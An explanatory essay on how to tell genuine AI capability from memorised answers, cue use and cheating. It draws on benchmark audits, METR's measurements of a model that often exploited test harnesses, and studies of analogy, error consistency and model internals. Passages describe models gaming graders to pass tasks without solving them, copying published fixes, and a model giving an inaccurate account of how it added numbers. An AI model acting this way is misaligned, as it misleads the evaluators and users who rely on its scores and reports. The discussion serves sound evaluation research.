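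Knowing when to ignore a cue is not enough to establish a capability. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues, but it still did no better than chance once the cues stopped helping. Experts also know when to distrust a cue. A radiologist who learns that a patient has an old scar on one lung will give less weight to a shadow there. Her adjustment differs from BERT's because it follows from what she knows about the causes of shadows, and it makes her more accurate on patients unlike those she has seen before.

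All of this assumes that the tester knows the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. It favoured men, and even without an applicant's name it could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. If a tester scores such a tool against similar past decisions, favouring men may improve its score, and no drop in performance will appear. The tester would first need a better measure of who is a strong candidate, such as how well people did the job once hired.

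## Do remembered answers and cheating count as capability?

Suppose four programmers take a test in which they must fix a calendar program that wrongly gives February 1900 a 29th day. All four pass. Anna has seen this bug before and remembers the corrected line. Ben remembers that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, and writes a fix from that rule. Carla, who is allowed to search the web, finds a published fix and pastes it in. David gets the grading program to report a pass without fixing the calendar program.

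Anna's pass shows that she can recall this repair, but it is little evidence of whether she can fix other bugs. Sometimes a tester does want to measure recall, for example by asking for the capital of Mongolia.

Ben's pass is evidence that he can repair any program with the same fault, but not that he knows when his rule applies. In the Julian calendar 1900 was a leap year, so he would introduce an error if he applied his rule to a correct Julian calendar. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) found similar mistakes in language models. It altered 279 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and every model it tested did worse on the versions with substantial changes. Many errors came from using a memorised technique without checking that it still suited the problem.

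Carla's pass shows that she can find a solution and use it, which is a large part of a working programmer's job, but she may be stuck when nobody has published a repair. David's pass shows only that he can satisfy the grader, though he may also be able to repair calendars. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got very high scores without solving the problem. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they had not merely misunderstood what users wanted.

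Asking Anna and Ben to show their working doesn't reliably distinguish them. In one case in *LogitTrace* (2025), a model given only a few keywords from a problem still produced the right answer with a full explanation.

Copying doesn't show that a system lacks the skill either. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects and found that one model had copied published solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, though it may have remembered some of the solutions from training.

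Chance probably explains few of the 114 losses. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. If these changes were only run-to-run variation, the two numbers should have been about equal.

### The arithmetic of contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If a model answers a share *c* of the items from memory, always correctly, and gets a share *u* of the others right, then

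score = c + (1 − c) × u

If the model remembers half of the items and scores 80 per cent, then 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5*u*, so *u* is 0.6. Its accuracy on the unseen half is 60 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much the model remembers:

| Share of items answered from memory | Accuracy on the rest, if the total score is 80% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that the tester knows *c*, but testers rarely do. It also assumes that the model uses every answer it has stored. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation, where the model has stored an item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. A model can memorise an item without exploiting it. If it has stored half of the items but uses only half of those, and treats the other stored items as new, the 25 per cent row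 applies and its accuracy on unseen items is 73 per cent.

To measure how much contamination raised the score, the tester also needs to know how the model would have done on the remembered half without remembering the answers. If the two halves are equally hard, it would have scored 60 per cent on both, so contamination added 20 points. But well-known items might be easier. If the model would have solved 90 per cent of them anyway, its clean score would be 75 per cent, and contamination added only 5 points.

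### Original and altered tests

Testers can estimate the effect of memory by changing familiar items and seeing how far the score drops. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from public Python projects. Each task gives a model the project's code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check the model's fix.

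Chen and colleagues reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing its behavior. They checked that the original bug was still there and that everything else still worked.

| Model | Original tasks solved | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
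| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's 14.4-point drop is not directly comparable with the others because Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of contamination. Rewording the description alone did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points, so a tester who changed only the description would have concluded that memorization hardly mattered.

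The altered code might simply be harder to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both before and after the changes. This evidence is useful but not very strong, because the model lost only about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss here would be four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

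The drops also don't show that the models remembered the repairs themselves. In one task from Django, a popular framework for building websites, a model submitted the same repair with and without the changes, but it needed 217 actions with them and 37 without. It could no longer rely on its familiarity with Django's layout, which is useful knowledge for anyone who works on Django. The drop is therefore stronger evidence against a claim about code in general than against one about well-known projects.

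Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used for comparison small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, so the amount of contamination was known. After a correction for the difficulty of the rewording, these models scored 19 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases. Two models trained only on legitimate practice items showed no such advantage.

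On HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves choosing the most likely ending to a passage, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Without a clean model for comparison, a tester would have attributed a contaminated model's whole drop to memory.

The same caution applies to *AlgoBench* (2026), which compares published programming problems with altered versions. GPT-4o's score fell by 38.2 points on altered problems from 2020 and by 23.1 points on those from 2024. *AlgoBench* treats the gap as a measure of how much memorisation can contribute. But part of the gap may arise because the altered problems are harder, whatever their age. The 15-point difference between the two drops is better evidence of memory, since older problems have had more time to get into training data.

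Contamination can raise scores without changing which model comes first, because all the scores rise together if every model has seen much the same items. Xiao and Cheng compared the rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased items and found a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. But these were older models, and the method cannot detect contamination that all of them share equally.

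Rankings are less stable when some models were trained on more of the answers than others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, some about events that happened before a model's training data ended. Accuracy on those questions was up to 26 points higher, and rankings with and without contamination had a correlation of only 0.532. On clean questions, about later events, the lead of cloud-based models over models run locally shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 per cent, which suggests that much of the cloud-based models' apparent forecasting skill was knowledge of what had happened.

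### Credit without skill, and skill without credit

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit by OpenAI, reports scoring errors in both directions. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4 per cent).

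In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct repair with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three, so a model that fixed only the described fault failed. A further 5.1 per cent had other problems.

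OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, a model that solved every sound task and failed the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of what looked like missing ability may have been due to flawed tests.

The audit also found that some credit seemed to come from memory. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, each of them reproduced the original repair or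 exact details of the description. This shows that they had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, so it doesn't give a value for *c* in the arithmetic.

The two errors can also cancel out in a single task. GPT-5.2 may have been able to make the change the description asked for, and have needed its memory only for the name it left out. It would then have deserved to pass, but would have done so by remembering something irrelevant to the skill being tested. An equally skilled model that had never seen Django's release notes would fail. Thirty-one tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

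OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so a model can get undeserved credit without remembering an answer or cheating.

Dan and colleagues say a sound task must pass every solution that follows the instructions and fail every other solution. They repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and discarded 89. One task was to list the applications on a Mac, and its tests required the name "Sample" where the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No model had passed before Dan and colleagues added a sentence about removing the ending. Afterward, all five systems they tested passed.

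Physics benchmarks have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade answers on six of them. Errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63 per cent of the apparent mistakes the experts audited.

### Three scores for one model

To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then tests the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

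In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. The time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Claim it would support |
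|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task the model completes by permitted means, given how often it cheats |
| Discard the run | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long a task it can complete when it doesn't cheat |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | How long a task it can get the scorer to accept |

A model's measured success rate can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent.

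If cheating had been impossible, the model would have solved between three and seven of the ten tasks, assuming the other six runs came out the same. Counting cheating as failure measures its skill correctly only if it would have failed all four tasks it cheated on. Discarding those four runs amounts to assuming that it would have solved half of them. This overestimates its skill if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, and underestimates it if it cheats mainly to save effort on tasks it can. Harding and Sharadin's rule that only attempts at the task count as evidence would favour discarding the runs, but they also warned against relying on a narrow range of attempts.

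When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range of the tasks, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The lowest figure also has problems. Its interval extends to 40 hours, well past the 16-hour limit. The figure also depends on how well METR detects cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. If they miss a run that involved cheating, it still counts as a success and makes the horizon too long, while a wrongly flagged run makes it too short. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different figure.

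For these reasons, METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. In January, METR (2026) estimated that its time horizons were usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the newest models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of at least 24.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says that the figure of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. This fits METR's judgement, but the figure could still be inaccurate.

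### Whether cheating should count

The case for counting such successes is that they show what a system can bring about. Real computer systems also have faults, and someone worried about what a model might do to those systems needs to know that it can find and exploit the faults. Marking the run as a failure leaves this skill out of the score. It may also hide the skill being tested, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets the same mark as one that could pass only by cheating. A safety tester who uses the lowest score could then underestimate both skills.

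The case for excluding remembered answers and cheating is that they don't show the skill the test is meant to measure. A company that gives a model a week's programming work wants a working program, not just a message that all the tests have passed. Cheating also depends on a fault in the grader, so it should stop working once the grader is fixed, while a real solution would still pass.

The case for excluding cheating runs is stronger when the claim is about programming skill. A time horizon of 270 hours would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol can do more than six weeks of a programmer's work, and the cheating runs aren't evidence for or against that. As measures of skill, they are closer to missing answers than to wrong ones. The best remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the task again, as Dan and colleagues did when they blocked GitHub. The model had copied 351 solutions, and it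 solved 237 of those tasks without copying, so counting all 351 as successes or all as failures would have misstated what it could do on its own.

Counting cheating as failure is still the right rule for a customer who wants to know how often a model will do the work properly. If the model could complete a task but usually cheats, the customer doesn't get the work. How often it does the work properly depends on what it tends to do, which can change with its instructions or further training even if its skill stays the same.

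The rules of the test also matter. If the testers allow web searches, a model that finds a published fix has done what they asked, and its success supports the claim that it can solve problems with web access. If they forbid searching, the same steps are cheating. When the rules don't cover searching, the score is hard to interpret, because two testers could look at the same run and disagree about whether the model did the task.

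Successful cheating can support a claim about a different capability, such as finding faults in software. But a single success against one badly written grader may depend on a fault that few other systems share. To show a general ability, testers would need to try the model on a range of systems with different faults, including some that were not part of its training.

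## How can one find out which process produced an output?

If a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?", it may have added the numbers, remembered the sum, or followed an earlier instruction to answer 57 to every question. The answer alone doesn't show which process it used, so testers have to change the question, compare mistakes or look inside the model.

### Changing the question

In Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is attempting to add, the output should change when the tester changes the numbers and stay the same when the tester changes only the wording.

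| Question | System that adds | System told to output 57 | System told to pick a random number from 50 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57, by luck |
| What is 24 + 34? | 58 | 57 | varies |
| What is the sum of 23 and 34? | 57 | 57 | varies |

The system told to output 57 fails because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers. The tester can confirm this explanation by changing 57 to 62 in the instruction, which should change the output to 62. Replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference. The system that picks at random fails because its answer can change when only the wording does. It has a 1 in 11 chance of repeating its answer, so the tester should reword the question several times.

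A system can pass this test without being good at addition. If its sums are always one too low, it will answer 56, 57 and 56, which meets both conditions. Harding and Sharadin would say it is attempting to add and failing.

If the two conditions are taken literally, a system that multiplies also meets them, because it would answer 782, then 816, then 782 again. The tester should therefore predict the new answer, not just check that it differs from the old one.

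One changed question is rarely enough to identify the process. The table of 6,000 sums will usually contain a single random pair, but the chance that it contains all of twenty random pairs is about 1 in 400.

For some tasks, testers can hardly apply the condition about wording. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so there may be no change that should leave the output the same. Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge that it is unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a model can no longer rely on a memorised version.

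### When a competent system fails

Suppose a model answers 57 to the original question but 75 to "What is twenty-three plus thirty-four?" It has failed the test, but it may be able to add and just have trouble turning words into numerals. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence. On their account, a cause of failure is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes.

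Unequal instructions can create such a factor. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of steps before it answers. In one test, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With the same parameters, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more steps.

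One mechanism can also interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised in training interfered with that method. Its accuracy on new sums improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

Anyone can imagine an auxiliary factor to explain any failure, so people who appeal to one need evidence. The best evidence is an experiment in which removing the suspected factor, while keeping everything else the same, restores the performance. Researchers found this hard to do in a dispute about analogies that began in 2023.

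### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say i j k l should change to i j k m. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem, and in 2023 the psychologists concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

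GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training, so it might have been continuing familiar sequences. In Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of problem when tested with a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each problem.

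People averaged 75 per cent on the simplest problems across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 45 per cent for GPT-4 and 35 per cent for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones, especially the symbols. Both people and models did badly on the hardest problems, where people scored 26 per cent and the best model scored 20 per cent.

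In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that the new problems require counting, which language models do poorly. In one problem, the alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n, b f z t changed to b f z n, and the model had to change p d i c in the same way. Webb and colleagues thought a model had to work out each letter's position, converting the example to 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10. The letters p d i c are at positions 21 to 24, so the letter at position 25 replaces the last one, which gives p d i s.

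To test this explanation, the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to find the letters' positions, and then did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse.

This experiment did not isolate counting. Without code, GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out lengthy reasoning first, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra reasoning. The code also turned an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, so a model that could handle only familiar sequences might have succeeded too. The experiment does show that GPT-4 could solve the problems with these aids.

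Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving the problem requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that p is the 21st letter. They had checked whether the models knew this by asking for the letter after or before a given one. In the reordered alphabets, GPT-4 always gave the next letter correctly and the previous one 97 per cent of the time. GPT-3 gave the next letter correctly only 82 per cent of the time. If a problem required three such steps, GPT-3 would get all three right about 55 per cent of the time. Trouble finding the next letter could therefore explain many of GPT-3's failures, but few of GPT-4's.

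Lewis and Mitchell also ran an experiment without alphabets, in which the models had to complete a grid of digits by finding the pattern in its rows and columns. GPT-4 scored 81 per cent when the empty cell was always at the bottom right, but 48 per cent when it could be anywhere. People scored 72 per cent on the first kind of grid and 77 per cent on the second. Trouble counting letters cannot explain GPT-4's drop, and GPT-4 located the empty cell in all nine grids used to test whether it could. But language models write from left to right, so filling a gap in the middle may be an auxiliary difficulty.

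Replacing the digits in the grids with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score, which was still 79 per cent. This is evidence against it having relied on memorised patterns of particular digits. The models' failures on one variation therefore don't show that they would fail on every variation.

Millière and Rathkopf later gave some support to the counting explanation. They pointed out that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but can look back at the alphabet as they work. The same demand could therefore affect people and models differently, which is a possible but undemonstrated explanation of the gap.

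These results are now mostly of historical interest as evidence about language models. Both groups tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell left models trained to reason at length for later work. Even if a current model solved all of these problems, its success would not show why GPT-4 failed.

### Writing an answer or choosing one

A chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people first think it costs $3. A tester can ask a language model to write the coat's price, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to $1.50 and $3. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) made such comparisons with 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

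They also tested models on grids of digits, predicting a passage's last word, and judging grammar. For grammar, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models generally did worse when the format made an extra demand, such as writing an answer or interpreting a question about grammar. The difference tended to be smaller in larger models, though this trend was not statistically significant for the questions about prices. The difference also shrank as one model was trained.

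Guessing may account for part of this pattern. A model that guesses can get half the questions right when there are two options, but it will almost never write the right price. The gap between the formats will therefore shrink as models improve, even if writing an answer is no harder than choosing one. Hu and Frank's smallest models were close to guessing. They assigned slightly more probability to the right price than to the intuitive one, but their most probable answers were neither.

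Guessing between options cannot explain the word-prediction results, because Hu and Frank measured the probability of the right word, either directly after the passage or after a question asking what comes next. The gap between the two formats was still smaller in larger models. A tester who uses only the more demanding format may therefore overestimate how much more a large model knows than a small one.

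### Comparing mistakes

When two systems get nearly everything right, their many shared successes are little evidence that they work in the same way. The few items that they get wrong are more informative. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), used this idea to compare people with image classifiers. Their measure, error consistency, shows whether two systems are right and wrong on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict:

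κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. If each system gets 90 per cent of items right and their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 per cent of items and both wrong on 1 per cent, which gives an agreement of 82 per cent.

Now suppose that 50 of each system's 100 errors are on the same items. Each system also has 50 errors of its own, so they disagree on 100 items and agree on 900. The observed agreement is 0.90, and

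κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If all 100 errors coincided, κ would be 1. With only ten shared errors, the number expected by chance, it would be 0.

Two systems can reach a κ of 0.44 without sharing a process if the same items are hard for both. Suppose 100 of the items are hard and 900 are easy. Each system fails on 70 of the hard items and 30 of the easy ones, and within each group their errors are independent. They will then share about 49 errors on the hard items (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and about one on the easy items. Those 50 shared errors give a κ of 0.44, though the systems may have nothing in common except that blurred pictures are harder for both.

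A tester who knows which items are hard can calculate κ separately for the hard and easy items. In this example, it would be zero for both. But this correction can also remove evidence that two systems use the same method. Sums that require carrying are harder for anyone who carries, so two systems that both carry will share errors on them. If the tester groups those sums as hard items, the correction will discard some of that evidence.

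Faulty answer keys raise κ too. If 40 of the 1,000 items have the wrong answer in the key, two systems that answer them correctly will appear to share 40 errors. Two language models might also share errors because both learned the same false statement from the same website, even if they use it differently.

Two sets of answers can have a low κ even when the same process produced both. Suppose a pupil always adds by carrying but slips at random on one sum in ten. If she does the same sums on Monday and Tuesday, she will mostly get different ones wrong, and the κ between her two sets of answers will be about zero. Testers should therefore compare each system with itself before they compare it with another.

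The specific wrong answer can reveal more about a process than the fact that it was wrong. Two pupils who both answer 75 to 47 + 38 have probably forgotten to carry, but κ doesn't distinguish 75 from 95 because both are wrong. In letter-string problems, some wrong answers follow a rule that fits the example. If f g h i changes to f g h j, someone might replace the last letter of e f g h with j, giving e f g j instead of e f g i. Webb and colleagues report that 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data. The kinds of mistakes were similar, but this doesn't show that people and GPT-4 made them on the same problems.

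### Changing a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test causes directly. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues studied a sentiment classifier (a model that judges whether a text is favourable) that relied on actors' names. Suppose such a classifier calls a lukewarm film review favourable when the review mentions actor A and unfavourable when it mentions actor B. Swapping the names shows that the output depends on them, but it doesn't show which part of the model responds to them.

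To find which components carry the name's influence, researchers can copy internal activity from one run to another, as in the test for a carry. They run the review with actor B but give one component the activity it had with actor A. If the output becomes favourable, that component carries at least some of the name's influence.

Researchers can also switch the component off and test the classifier on reviews in which the name points to the wrong verdict. If its accuracy rises from 40 to 85 per cent, for example, it must have had another way of judging the reviews, which the name had been overriding. If its accuracy rises only to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, there is no sign of a second method. Someone who saw only the original 40 per cent could not tell these cases apart.

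Switching off a component can also disturb other processes. Researchers can check for this by switching off similar components chosen at random, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays for comparison. If the output does not change, the component may still normally contribute to it, because mechanisms in language models can replace or compensate for one another, as Queloz and Beckmann point out.

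### Checking the steps on the way

Every correct sorting method gives the same final list, but different methods produce different lists along the way. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and moves each to its place among those already sorted. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the first three numbers are already in order. The 3 swaps with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops when it reaches the 2.

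In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a network from a standard benchmark for learning algorithms. Training rewarded the network for producing the sorted list and for matching the steps of insertion sort. It became much better at producing the sorted list but hardly improved at matching the steps.

The researchers then fed the network's internal activity at each step into the part that normally produces the final answer. They did this for 64 lists of 16 numbers.

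| Step | Sorted lists decoded from the network | Lists that insertion sort had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |

Insertion sort finished five of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. The network had enough information to produce half of the sorted lists by step 4, so it was almost certainly not carrying out insertion sort. Mylonas and Spyropoulos say their test does not identify the method the network used instead. They were also using the network's output part in an unusual way, because the network doesn't normally give an answer at step 4.

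The researchers built another network that can store only certain states between steps, such as which number it is moving. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers and matched the intermediate states of insertion sort throughout. But it relied on the researchers to supply the result of each comparison between neighbouring numbers, and they also trained it to recognise when it had finished inserting a number. Without that training signal, it could not sort even lists of 16.

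Researchers often look for intermediate information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal activity. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) probed a small model that learned to follow chains of relations between invented entities. The probes tested whether the model's activity contained information about answers it could not yet give but later learned.

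With 40 possible answers, random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. On questions in sentence form, the probe was right 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for choosing answers by how common they were. On questions written in symbols, the figures were 10.2 and 4.6 per cent. Lam-Muir concludes that some information was present, but not that the model had worked out the answer or used the information.

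A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's answer. The sorting study partly avoids this problem because it used the network's own output part instead of a new classifier. To show that a model uses the information, researchers still have to change it and see whether the output changes.

### Asking the model how it did it

Asking a model to explain its method is much easier than examining its internals, but the answer can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it had added two numbers, described carrying the one, a method it had not used. The description was a correct account of how to add, so nobody could have spotted the error from the text alone.

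Webb and colleagues noted that when GPT-4 solved the letter problems correctly, it usually also stated the rule accurately. Those statements are good evidence that GPT-4 could describe the rule, but weaker evidence that it used the rule to find the answer. The code it ran is better evidence of how it found the answer, because running the code was part of solving the problem.

The steps a model writes before its answer can also be part of the process, since the model reads its earlier text as it continues. Millière and Rathkopf cite studies of models' internals confirming that models take information from these steps. A tester can check whether a model relied on a particular step by changing it. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 and writes that 7 + 8 = 15. The tester changes 15 to 16 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 86, it relied on that line. If it still answers 85, it may have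 ignored the line or noticed the mistake.

Written reasoning can also show how a model reached an answer when the answer alone does not. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that was not explicitly requested in the task, which was good evidence that the model was relying on memory. But a clear derivation is only weak evidence against memory, since the model in *LogitTrace* produced a full explanation from only a few keywords.

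Text that contains information the question didn't supply reveals more about how a model produced its answer than text that merely makes sense. But a model can use a remembered answer without mentioning where it came from, so the absence of such information does not rule out memory.

### What the methods can rule out

The complete table and a program that adds give the same answer to every question about two-digit sums, but researchers can distinguish them with an intervention. If researchers change the program's carry from 1 to 0 while it adds 47 and 38, its answer will fall from 85 to 75. They cannot make this change to the table, because it has no carry.

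Even interventions may leave several algorithms that fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found. Each method excludes some explanations and leaves others open:

| Method | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the question | A process that predicts different answers to the new questions | A process that gives the same answers to every question tried |
| Remove an extra demand | The claim that a system which now succeeds lacked the ability | Other help from the new format, such as easier guessing |
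| Compare errors | Unrelated errors, if κ is well above zero | Shared difficulty, training data or faulty answer keys as the cause |
| Change internal activity | The claim that a component has no influence, if the output changes | Another component that can do the same work, or another algorithm that fits |
| Check intermediate states | A procedure whose steps the system doesn't follow | Other procedures, or stored information that the system doesn't use |
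| Read the model's explanation | The claim that it lacked a fact which it mentions unprompted | A process different from the one it describes |
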